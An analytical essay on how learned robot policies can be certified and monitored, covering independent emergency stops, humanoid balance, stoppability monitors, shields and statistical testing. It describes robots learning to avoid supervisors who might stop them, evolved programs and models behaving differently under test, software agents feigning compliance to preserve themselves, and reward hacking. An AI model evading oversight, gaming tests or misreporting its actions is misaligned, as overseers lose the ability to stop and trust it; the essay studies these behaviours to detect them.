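We can infer almost nothing about evasive behaviour from the absence of recorded incidents. Accident registers record harm, and a robot that keeps away from its supervisor may cause none until the day she needs the emergency stop. Even then, the report might record only that she was too late. An operator would be more likely to detect this behaviour before anyone was hurt by comparing its robots' routes on her shifts with their routes on other people's shifts.

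## Whether an independent stop makes the robot's tendencies irrelevant

A safety engineer might reply that nobody needs to detect such a habit, because the robot stops for people whatever its policy has learned. This is the strongest defence of the current standards, and it has four premises:

1. The stop works through hardware and software that the policy cannot influence.
2. The stop acts in time.
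3. A stopped robot is harmless.
4. The harm in question is one that stopping prevents.

If all four are true, an assessor can certify the stop and ignore the neural network.

### Why the argument suits a slow wheeled robot

Suppose someone replaced the warehouse robot's policy with one that always drives at the nearest person at 1 m/s, the highest speed the safety controller allows. With the reaction and braking times used earlier (0.2 s and 0.3 s), the robot travels 350 mm between detecting the person and stopping. The protective field is much longer than that, so the robot would not run the person over, though working near it would be very unpleasant. Once it stops, its brakes hold without power or computation.

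The stop's failure rate limits how many collisions failed stops can cause. The fleet of 1,000 robots in the earlier example would have about 0.8 dangerous failures a year. If each failure leads to at most one collision before someone takes the robot out of service, failed stops cause at most 0.8 collisions a year on average, however badly the policy drives. A cautious policy would cause far fewer, because technicians would usually find the fault before anyone stepped in front of the robot. The policy therefore still affects the risk, but it can't raise the average above this limit.

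The ceiling covers only component failures. People can also get hurt while every component works as specified, and then the policy may matter a great deal.

### Whether the policy can influence the stop

A separate safety computer with its own scanner and power switches gives the policy very little to influence. But a second computer adds size, weight and power consumption, so some designers run the policy and the safety functions on one chip. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) divide a chip with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that runs two operating systems and keeps them isolated from each other. One side runs the neural network under Linux. The other handles the sensors and motors and runs the safety monitor and a simple backup controller.

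The two sides still share memory. A network that uses too much memory bandwidth could delay the stop without sending the safety software any commands, so the hypervisor reserves bandwidth for each side. The manufacturer has to show that the hypervisor works, because a fault there could affect both sides.

A stop isn't independent if it is only a message to the program running the policy. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company added a dedicated safety computer to its humanoid, Digit, which can step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. Agility told Claims Journal that a software-based safety mechanism controls how the newest model, Digit 5, responds to people. Such a mechanism can be independent if it runs on suitable hardware, but the term "software-based" doesn't show whether it does.

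Safety controllers also have settings, such as the length of the protective field. A policy that outputs only speeds and turning rates cannot edit them, although a language model with access to the robot's operating system might. A small policy could still affect them indirectly if it also decides when the robot reports that it is docking, and the robot then uses a shorter protective field. Because the robot stops less often and makes more deliveries in docking mode, training could favour reporting it in an open aisle. The manufacturer can prevent this by making the safety controller confirm the robot's position with the controller's own sensors.

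### Whether the stop acts in time

A scanner near the floor monitors a thin horizontal slice of space. It detects ankles, but it can miss a worker who leans out from a rack above the beam. Training can produce a policy that exploits this gap, even if nothing in the policy represents it, when driving where the sensors detect less earns more reward, as in the story of the vacuum cleaner that drove backwards.

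Engineers create some gaps deliberately. They shorten or switch off ("mute") part of the protective field at a packing station, because a robot could never reach the station if its scanner treated it as an obstacle. Stops are rare in a muted zone, so a policy can learn to favor it for the same reason as the corridor without a supervisor. Suppose the risk assessment assumed each robot would enter the zone 20 times a shift to dock. If the policy learns to use the zone as a shortcut and enters 200 times, workers there face ten times the exposure that the assessment assumed.

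The emergency stop has a different weakness in that it needs a person within reach. If the robot drives away at 1 m/s and the supervisor starts four metres behind it, walking at 1.6 m/s, she needs almost seven seconds to catch up, and she can't catch up at all if it drives as fast as she walks. A remote stop solves this wherever the supervisor can see the robot and the radio link works.

Staff may also disable a stop that trips too often. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, reports that about 1,000 experts estimated that people had tampered with the safeguards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, either permanently or at times. One reason was to simplify or speed up work. The estimate covers only stationary machines, so it does not give a rate for mobile robots. In introducing a survey it conducted between 2020 and 2022, DGUV notes that safety experts in all industries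 still report tampering.

The policy can add to this temptation. If it drives the robot so close to people and racks that the robot stops 60 times a shift for 20 seconds each, the robot loses 20 minutes of work. A shift leader who is behind on orders might then shorten the protective field. The policy would have weakened the stop indirectly, by making it a nuisance. According to DGUV, manufacturers and operators now have a duty to prevent incentives for defeating safeguards. An assessor could reasonably ask how many stops per shift a new policy causes, which is easy to measure.

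### Harm that stopping does not prevent

If a robot stops in front of a fire exit during an alarm, its scanner will keep it there while it detects people trying to leave, and they may be unable to push it aside with its brakes on. The robot may have been there because of its learned policy. If few people use the exit bay on a normal day, training could favour waiting there because the robot is rarely interrupted.

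An independent stop also doesn't make a robot give way. Suppose a hospital delivery robot meets a nurse pushing a bed along a narrow corridor. The scanner stops the robot, but the bed can't get past. When the nurse pulls back, the protective field clears and the robot drives into the space she left. A policy trained among simulated people who always step aside could learn that driving straight at people clears the way. The robot never touches anyone, but the patient arrives late. In a warehouse, a worker might step into a forklift lane to get around such a robot.

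A person whose foot is under a wheel needs the robot to move off, and brakes that hold firmly make that harder. Designers can deal with each of these cases separately, for example by adding a manual brake release or banning the robot from exit bays, but a more reliable scanner stop doesn't help with any of them.

### Whether a stopped robot is harmless

A wheeled robot is *fail-passive*, meaning it reaches its safe state when it loses power. A humanoid would fall, so its safe state depends on its balancing policy, which is often learned. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, an August 2026 Siemens study by Ding, Cui and colleagues, calls this the *fail-passive gap*.

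Researchers built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 to find out where certification fails. The robot carried a one-inch cube between two stations on a conveyor. The conveyor enclosed most of the 3 m by 1.5 m workspace, and a light curtain (a set of beams that detects anything crossing them) guarded the open side. When someone broke the beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller outside the robot sent a stop message over a wireless link with built-in error checks. A program on the G1's onboard computer received the message and commanded the walking policy to bring the robot to a balanced halt. The robot stayed stopped until an operator reset the system.

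Certified components make up the whole chain as far as the wireless message. To show what such a chain can achieve, Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for the emergency stop of an ordinary machine:

| Part of the stop | Reference design: dangerous failures per hour | G1 cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $9.06 \times 10^{-10}$ | Certified components; rate not yet calculated |
| Evaluation (safety controller) | $5.00 \times 10^{-9}$ | Certified components; rate not yet calculated |
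| Reaction | $1.45 \times 10^{-9}$, for two switches that cut the power | Onboard computer and balancing policy; no established rate |
| Total | $7.35 \times 10^{-9}$ (PL e) | Unknown |

Calculating the two missing rates for detection and evaluation is routine. The main obstacle is the reaction, because the G1 has no counterpart to the switches and depends on its balancing policy instead. Nobody has established how often that policy fails dangerously. Without that rate, the stop as a whole has no performance level.

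The response time is uncertain for the same reason. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 s. The light curtain, input module and safety controller account for up to 61 ms, the wireless link for 39 ms and reception on the robot for 20 ms. The robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 s to stop. More than 90% of the worst case is therefore time that they could measure but not certify.

The 1.1 s figure also applies only when the wireless link is working normally. The system allows up to 192 ms of silence before it treats the link as lost, which raises the worst case to nearly 1.3 s.

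In 1.1 s, a person at the standard walking speed covers 1.76 m, which is more than the width of the cell. The robot may be walking towards the light curtain at the same time. Beijing Daily (2026) reports that China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, recommend that the robots move at no more than 0.5 m/s near people. Even at that speed, the robot could add 0.55 m to the separation distance.

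A humanoid robot can fall if it stops too abruptly. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the floor, but with one foot in the air it has to finish the step first. Engineers therefore can't always make it safer by braking harder, as they almost always can with a slow wheeled robot.

Ding and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They cut the connection by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its cable or halting the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one out of five such stops would still have about a 7% chance of staying upright in all 12. Ding and colleagues left the full measurements of stopping distance and false alarms to a later study.

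Ding and colleagues do not claim that the complete system meets PL e. The G1 robot's onboard computer is ordinary commercial hardware, so the program that receives the stop message, its handover to the balancing policy, and the policy itself are all uncertified. The type of stop is also unsettled. Under the electrical standard EN 60204-1, a category 0 stop cuts power at once, category 1 cuts it after a controlled halt, and category 2 leaves it on. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's halt to category 1. But a robot that needs power to stay standing seems closer to category 2, which the emergency stop standard, ISO 13850, does not allow.

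Agility Robotics had the same problem with its own humanoid robot, Digit, which fell whenever communication failed under an earlier external safety controller. The company then added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers.

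Digit 5, which Agility designed to work without barriers, can sit down as well as stop when people are close. Sitting is a promising answer to the fail-passive gap because a seated robot has a shorter distance to fall. But the robot can only sit down safely if its balance control is working.

A humanoid's safety system therefore depends on a form of self-protection, the learned habit of staying upright, to keep the robot from falling on someone during a stop. Developers who tried to train out all self-protection would make the stop more dangerous.

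No published standard yet covers how to certify a halt in which the robot keeps its balance. Work on the draft standard for actively balancing industrial robots began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so the standard should appear around mid-2028.

### Predicting whether a robot can still stop

If a humanoid can stop safely only from some positions, software could try to predict which ones. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define a state's *stoppability* as the probability that an emergency stop from there will succeed:

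$$V_{\text{stop}}(x)=\Pr(\text{stable stance within } T_{\max},\ \text{no fall or collision}\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's state when the stop begins, including its posture and movement, and $T_{\max}$ is the time allowed. To estimate this probability, the researchers recorded a G1 picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down. They replayed moments from these recordings in a simulator, triggered the stop at each one and noted whether it succeeded. They then trained a neural network to predict the result. While the robot works, the network monitors it and can trigger a stop before the robot enters a state from which stopping would fail.

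About 28% of stops at moments sampled evenly from simulated runs would have ended in a fall or a collision. Most of these failures happened while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. Its legs typically stayed still while its upper body hit something, because the stopping policy had no information about the surroundings. A humanoid can therefore do damage while stopping even if it keeps its balance.

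The monitor's accuracy depends on how cautious its threshold is. At the most cautious setting in one simulated test, it recognised 99.4% of unsafe states but only 62% of safe ones. At a middle setting, it recognised about 94% of both. On five new runs recorded from the real robot, it recognised 94% of unsafe states and 70% of safe ones. A monitor that raises the alarm in 30% of safe states would often interrupt work, giving staff a strong reason to switch it off.

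Sun and colleagues argue that detecting more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies the requirements of SIL 2. This confuses two measures. Their figure is the share of test cases that the monitor classified correctly, whereas SIL 2 for a function in frequent use allows fewer than $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour. Suppose the robot enters an unsafe state once an hour and the monitor misses 0.62% of them. That makes $6.2 \times 10^{-3}$ misses per hour, over 6,000 times the SIL 2 limit. (SIL 2 does have a limit of 1% failures per demand, but it applies to functions needed no more than about once a year.)

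A test score also holds only for conditions like those in the test. When Sun and colleagues raised the simulated floor friction, the share of unsafe states that the monitor detected fell from 89% to 75%. Retraining the robot's main policy could have a similar effect, because the monitor was trained on states that the old policy produced. A new policy that moves faster or leans further may reach states missing from that training data. The policy's tendencies can therefore affect the monitor's accuracy, even though the monitor is meant to make those tendencies irrelevant.

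In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) try to remove this dependence. They trained a stopping policy that receives no information about the robot's task, along with two estimators. One predicts the probability of a successful stop, and the other measures how close the robot is to falling. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable for five consecutive control steps (a tenth of a second). Otherwise its joints only damp its movement as it goes down.

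In simulation, the stopping policy safely stopped the robot from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, which were taken from recordings of human movement and had not appeared in its training. Stopping became much harder at speeds of around 2 to 3 m/s.

The decision rule is harder to judge. In simulated tests that resembled training, 797 of 16,161 stops would have failed, and the rule wrongly approved 31 of those 797 (3.9%). Long and colleagues quote this error rate beside the success rate for unfamiliar movements, but the estimators did worse on those movements. When judging from a single moment, the estimators wrongly approved 14.3% of the failing stops in the familiar tests and 18.5% in the unfamiliar ones.

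The rule also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. If damping always ends in a fall, the robot would fall in 14% of these emergency stops under the rule, compared with 5% if it always tried to stay upright. Nearly all the falls under the rule would be damped, which may be gentler on the robot. The paper does not measure whether damped falls are safer for a person beside it. Many of the tests began at running speed, so a slow factory robot should fall less often.

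On a real G1, Long and colleagues triggered the stop 30 times during each of five movements. It failed in 3% to 10% of trials for the three easiest movements, in half for the second-hardest and in 93% for the hardest. They had not recorded the robot's position and inferred the failures from the estimators' readings, so the hardware test isn't an independent check of the estimators.

Ding and colleagues accept that a monitor like this can reduce the remaining risk, but not that it provides a certifiable failure rate. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million hours, engineers would need to run it for about three million hours without a dangerous failure. They can rely on long records of wear for relays and brakes, but no comparable record exists for a balancing policy that changes with each software update.

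### Overriding the policy earlier

Designers can also add a safeguard that acts before an emergency stop becomes necessary. In *run-time assurance*, a simple, verified controller can take over from a complex one that engineers cannot verify. The classic version is the *Simplex architecture*, in which a monitor switches to the simple controller before the robot reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. Nesti and colleagues tested it on a small rover, with limits on variables such as speed and distance from obstacles. On the warehouse robot, a similar system could enforce a low speed at blind corners so that the scanner stop has enough time to work.

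It is hard to determine which states are recoverable. Engineers can calculate a safe estimate for a simple machine, but doing so is impractical for a complex one. If the estimate is too cautious, the simple controller takes over more often than it needs to. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem with a system that chooses among several verified controllers as conditions change. In their tests on path following for mobile robots, the system stayed safe when they introduced faults and when a learned controller was driving.

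A *shield* works on single actions. It checks each command from the policy and replaces any that would break a rule. One way to write such a rule is a *control barrier function*, a quantity $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The shield allows only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -k\,h$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to danger, the more slowly it may approach. Suppose the robot must stay half a metre from a rack, so $h = d - 0.5$, where $d$ is its distance in metres. If it drives straight at the rack at speed $v$, then $h$ shrinks at rate $v$, and with $k = 1$ per second the rule becomes $v \le d - 0.5$. The robot may drive at 1.5 m/s from two metres away, at 0.5 m/s from one metre, and not at all at half a metre. If the policy commands 1 m/s at a distance of one metre, the shield reduces it to 0.5 m/s.

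The guarantee depends on the assumptions behind the formula. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s rather than a stationary rack, the rule at one metre becomes $v + 1.6 \le 0.5$. The robot would have to reverse at 1.1 m/s or faster, which it can't do in time if it was driving forwards or has a wall behind it. Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can also make a robot *chatter*, or switch rapidly between commands.

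A shield that relies on the policy's own camera can fail when the policy does. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components, and recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors. A policy that keeps learning may also learn from the shield's overrides. Depending on how developers record them, it may learn to avoid places where the shield intervenes or to rely on the shield to correct its driving.

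The bigger limitation for evasive behaviour is that somebody has to write a rule against it. A shield that enforces speed and distance from people will let the robot take the detour round the supervisor, because staying away from people satisfies both rules. Designers can do a good deal about the problem once they have thought of it. They could require the robot to keep its emergency stop clear of walls, stay in view of the remote supervisor's cameras, or wait when a member of staff signals to it, and they could forbid it to wait in front of exits.

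*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats shields and similar safeguards as a practical complement to testing, because designers cannot anticipate everything a learned system will encounter. That role makes sense on a wheeled robot, where the final backup can simply be braking. On a humanoid, the backup has to keep the robot balanced or lower it safely to the floor. Sun et al. and Long et al. both use unverified policies for this, so run-time assurance does not yet close the fail-passive gap.

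### Which robots the argument covers

An independent stop lets an assessor largely ignore what a slow wheeled robot's policy has learned about speed or steering when judging whether the robot will run someone over. This holds on level floors, provided that the safety controller is separate, the scanners cover every direction of travel and staff leave them switched on. The assessor still needs to check where the robot waits, whether it gives way, and whether people can reach its emergency stop.

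For faster or heavier vehicles, the argument holds only where there is more clear space than many buildings have. At a corner where a person can appear within the stopping distance, that person's safety depends on how the policy approaches the corner, unless a verified speed limit applies there. If a language model controls the robot, the manufacturer must also ensure that the model cannot change the safety settings.

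The argument that an independent stop makes a robot's tendencies irrelevant applies to legged robots only in some settings. A small four-legged robot that loses power on a level floor drops a short distance onto its belly, so the argument probably holds there, but not on stairs. It holds for a humanoid behind barriers if the barriers keep people out of its reach and beyond the distance it can fall. It does not yet hold for a humanoid working beside people, because the robot needs its balancing policy in order to stop without falling on them.

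## Whether certification tests could detect a learned tendency

An assessor who can't ignore the policy would naturally test it. Suppose the warehouse robot has learned to take corridor B whenever a supervisor is in corridor A. A certification test would reveal this only if it triggered the detour, someone recognised the detour as a response to the supervisor, and the engineers ran enough trials to tell a habit from chance.

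### Whether a test would trigger the detour

In a type test, engineers examine one sample of a product to represent the rest. To test the scanner stop, an engineer puts a test piece in the robot's path and measures the robot's stopping time and distance. To test the emergency stop, she presses the button at an agreed moment. The robot is already on a route the engineer chose, so the test starts after the point where a detour would happen.

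Repeating a test doesn't help if the cue is missing. If the robot takes the detour only when it sees an orange vest near a fork, and the test hall has no fork, the detour will never appear. A heavy load, a low battery or a backlog of orders could also be cues, and a test engineer has little reason to include any of them when measuring brakes.

The policy in use may also differ from the one the engineers tested. If a manufacturer gets approval in January and sends out a new policy every month, by December its robots will be running a policy eleven updates newer than the approved one. Their stopping distance at a given speed has probably not changed, because the brakes are the same, but the corridors they choose may well have changed.

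### Organisms that played dead

Testing can also produce systems that behave well only under test. One example comes from digital evolution, in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes an experiment by the researcher Charles Ofria, who wanted to study how these programs cope with high mutation rates. To isolate that effect, he tried to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

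Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it.

He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose because some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any organism that out-replicated its ancestors there.

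Repeated testing would catch an organism that behaves at random, since one with a 50% chance of passing each test has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten independent tests. It would not catch an organism that changes its behavior in response to a cue found only in the test.

The organisms adapted because Ofria tested every mutant and only those that passed survived. A policy can adapt to a certification test only if the test influenced its training. Developers can easily cause this by running the test in their simulator and retraining until a version passes. This removes policies that avoid the supervisor in the test scene but keeps any that avoid her only elsewhere.

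Leike and colleagues compare their absent-supervisor world to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. Engineers programmed those cars to do this, but a policy could learn a similar distinction if a visible cue predicted a penalty during training. A robot steered by a language model might recognise a test from subtler cues. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the AI company Anthropic's audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice it made.

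### Whether anyone would recognise it

Even if the robot took the detour in front of an assessor, the record might show only a successful delivery. To detect the tendency, the assessor would have to record which corridor the robot chose and compare that with its choices in runs where the supervisor was absent.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) shows that a test recording only whether a robot completed its task can mistake failure for a sensible refusal. The study gave eight vision-language-action policies instructions that made no sense in the simulated scene, such as moving an object that was not there. Each run was paired with one that had the same starting position but a valid instruction. The policies completed the original task much less often when the instruction was invalid, but many of the robots were still attempting it and failing. In the failed runs, the robot often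 kept approaching the original target. For every policy, the paths in paired runs had an average similarity above 0.65 over the first 20 actions, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Hou and colleagues diagnosed failures only where the policy had succeeded in the matching run, since otherwise a failure might reflect poor skill. The corridor test needs a similar check, because a robot that never uses corridor A, even when the corridor is empty, provides no information about the supervisor.

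Assessors of robots that talk have another reason to look at actions. In 43% of the self-preservation cases that Zhang and colleagues found among software agents, the agent appeared to comply in conversation, but its log showed that it never took the step it had promised to take or claimed to have taken. A robot might similarly announce that it is coming in for maintenance and then continue its deliveries.

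### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robot pushes back against a person's grip with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of seeing no pushback in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot doesn't push back in any of 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate of pushing back is about 1%. At a site where people take hold of robots 100 times a day, a 1% rate would mean the robots push back about once a day.

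By the same reasoning, engineers need 3 million event-free hours to show a rate below one event per million hours by testing alone, which is 342 years of continuous running by one robot. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. The PL e limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour requires 30 million event-free hours.

A fleet of 1,000 robots running 6,000 hours a year would accumulate 3 million hours in six months. But the robots would already be working among people, the manufacturer could not update the policy during that time, and staff would have to notice every dangerous event. Hours in an empty warehouse would not be evidence of how the robots behave around people.

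### Why relays escape this problem

Two papers from 1993 set out the general argument. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Seeing one failure would take over a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They called failure rates below $10^{-7}$ per hour "ultrareliability". PL e falls in this range and PL d just outside it, so testing a robot to PL d is extremely expensive but not hopeless.

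Manufacturers still quote such low rates for brakes and relays because hardware wears out and breaks through physical processes. A relay maker can test many identical relays at once, switch them faster than normal to speed up the wear, and apply the results to the same type of relay in another machine. If two well-separated channels fail almost independently, designers can use the failure rates of their parts to calculate how rarely both will be out of action together, without having to observe a double failure. The allowance for common causes covers some of the remaining dependence.

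A software fault is present from the start, rather than caused by wear, and takes effect when the right inputs arrive. Separate copies of a program don't provide independent protection against it, and separately written versions may not either. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Robots that run the same policy share all its tendencies, and a second policy trained with the same reward might well share them too.

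Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a period without failures. If a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about one chance in a thousand of running another million. Test results help much more if the observer already has good reasons to trust the program.

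They also point out that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that engineers had no way to calculate its reliability in one environment from tests in another. This limits the use of simulation. At normal speed, 4,000 simulated robots would complete 3 million hours in about a month, but the resulting rate would apply only to the simulated warehouse. If the simulated supervisors behave differently from real ones, the rate could be badly wrong.

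Repairs raise a similar difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini argue that because a fix can introduce a new fault, engineers need another long period without failures before they can be confident in it. Retraining can change a policy in far more ways than correcting one line changes a program. By this argument, engineers would need a new failure-free period after each monthly update.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate very low failure rates. A system may still be much safer than anyone can prove. Strigini (2025), for example, noted in a talk that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe. The lack of a proven failure rate is therefore no evidence that a policy is dangerous, but it means that confidence in the policy has to come partly from sources other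 than accident counts.

### A test with two corridors

An assessor can detect a habit more easily than measure how often it injures someone. A robot may choose between corridors a hundred times a shift, but taking the longer one might contribute to an accident only once in ten years. A few hundred test runs can reveal a fairly strong preference.

The assessor would build both corridors, give the robot the same delivery on every run, and change only what is in corridor A:

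| In corridor A | What more use of corridor B would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing about people; this gives the baseline |
| A person with her arms full | The robot avoids people in general |
| A supervisor with a hand near the stop button, who never presses it | The robot responds to signs of a coming stop |
| The same supervisor, who stops 20% or 50% of runs | If use of B rises with the stop rate, the robot remembers stops or is still learning |
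| A slow door that causes the same average delay | The robot avoids delay, whatever the source |

The order of the runs should be random, and a random schedule should determine in advance which ones the supervisor will stop if the robot enters corridor A. Otherwise she might stop the robot more often when it drives badly. Load, battery level and starting position should vary in the same way under every condition. If they never varied, a policy without any randomness might repeat one run 200 times, and the assessor would learn little more than from a single run.

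For each run, the assessor records which corridor the robot chooses, how long after the order it chooses, and how close it comes to the supervisor. The assessor counts only what the robot does before a stop.

Defensive behaviour needs its own trials with the motors powered. A padded rig with a force gauge should hold the robot, so that nobody gets hurt if it resists. The assessor compares how hard the robot resists when a delivery is waiting with how hard it resists when it has no task. Resistance that comes from training against random pushes should be similar in both cases, so if it rises when a delivery is waiting, the task probably plays a part.

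The number of runs depends on the difference the assessor wants to be able to detect. Let $p_1$ be the share of runs through corridor B when A is empty, and $p_2$ the share when the supervisor is there. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none, each condition needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If the robot uses B on 10% of runs normally and 20% with the supervisor present, $n$ is about 200 runs per condition, or about 33 hours for both conditions at five minutes a run. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% would need only about 60 runs per condition, but detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would need more than 3,800. For forces, if repeated measurements have a standard deviation of 10 N, about 63 holds per condition would be enough to detect a difference of 5 N.

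An assessor who tries 20 different cues at a false-alarm rate of about 5% should expect about one false alarm even if the robot responds to none of them. Any positive result therefore needs confirmation with fresh runs.

A developer can learn more by varying the stop rate during training. Avoiding corridor A is worthwhile once the supervisor stops more than 10% of runs there, so the developer could train five policies with a 5% stop rate and five with a 20% rate. If stops drive the detour, only the policies trained at 20% should switch to corridor B. If all five of them switched and none of the others did, the result would be hard to dismiss, because if five of the ten policies switched at random, they would be exactly those five only once in 252 times.

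These tests don't rule out habits that depend on cues missing from them. But the developer can repeat them after each update, mostly in simulation, with a shorter check on the real floor.

### Reviewing rewards and intervention records

A reviewer with access to the training code could find the incentive for the detour before the robot drives. She can check how a stop affects the return, whether an attempt ends when a person takes over, and whether the record contains the action the policy commanded or what the wheels did. In the corridor example, finding the incentive takes one line of arithmetic.

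The reviewer can also check the intervention data for supervisors who stopped the robot at very different rates on the same routes, because that difference could reward a policy for telling them apart. If nobody recorded the reasons for the stops, she can't tell which were caused by bad driving and which by a blocked aisle, and that gap is worth reporting.

A review like this takes days rather than robot-years, and it covers cues that nobody thought to put in a test. But it reveals an incentive, which the policy may never have learned to act on. It also works less well for a robot that runs on a large pretrained model, because the final reward function may explain only a small part of the robot's behaviour. A robot maker that buys its policy from another company may not have the code to show reviewers.

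### Watching the fleet

Field logs record how the current version of the policy behaves in the real building with the real staff. They are the nearest equivalent to Ofria's final fix, which worked because he measured the organisms in their normal environment. At 100 trips a shift, one robot could log the 200 runs for each condition in four shifts, two with the supervisor and two without.

The comparison is much more convincing if the operator assigns supervisors to shifts at random for a few weeks, because supervisors' usual shifts may differ in traffic and workload. An operator could also compare routes before and after each update, and investigate any aisle the robots suddenly start avoiding.

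Logs contain only what the robot records, so a log of positions can reveal a detour but not how hard the robot pulled against someone's hand. Logs also reveal a learned tendency only after the robot has begun acting on it around people, so they can't replace tests before sale.

### Hazards without faults

Standards for road vehicles offer two further approaches. ISO 21448 deals with the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). It covers functional insufficiencies, where no part has failed, such as those that led the Cruise car to drag a pedestrian. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such behaviour, change the design or restrict its use, and then test for hazardous situations they had not thought of.

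A learned detour is the same kind of hazard, but engineers using ISO 21448 might not find it. They tend to look for things like glare, unusual objects and drivers who misunderstand the system. Someone would have to add "the policy loses reward when a person stops it" to the list of possible triggers, and would probably think of it only after reading the reward function.

UL 4600, an American standard aimed mainly at self-driving vehicles, requires a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a product is acceptably safe. It leaves the choice of tests largely to the manufacturer, but lists many matters to consider and requires an independent assessment. Once the product is in use, the manufacturer must also monitor whether the assumptions behind the argument still hold.

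For the warehouse robot, the safety case might claim that staff can always reach an emergency stop within five seconds. The manufacturer would then need evidence from realistic runs, and field data could later contradict the claim. Checking this claim would catch the detour's most dangerous effect, which is that staff can't reach the button in time, even if nobody knew why the robot was keeping its distance. If the manufacturer claimed only that the button works when someone presses it, the safety case could be complete and still miss the problem.

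### York's methods for learned components

The University of York has developed more specific guidance. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines templates for safety arguments with a process for collecting the evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS, together with ISO 21448, to a learned pedestrian detector for emergency braking. It reports that the process has six stages, from setting the scope to deployment, and produces 34 pieces of evidence. York's companion method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings.

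AMLAS was designed for networks that learn from labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Developers write a training plan instead of a dataset specification, and keep the reward function in a development log. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers can't see while they build the system. This removes the easiest way for training to adapt to the test. Imrie and colleagues also want testers to look for *reward hacking*, where a policy earns a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. Their example is a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse.

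One test of the method used a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal before its energy ran out on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on no more than 10% of missions. In 500 trials with random starting positions, it reached the goal 60.8% of the time and averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two requirements it had appeared to meet.

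The success rates are weaker evidence than they look. A vehicle with a true success rate of 60% would often score 57.6% in 250 trials by chance, and a score of 60.8% in 500 trials doesn't establish that the true rate exceeds 60%. An average of 15.5 steps also doesn't show that every mission took fewer than 20. The rise in time spent in unsafe zones is more informative, and it came from starting positions that random trials would rarely have included.

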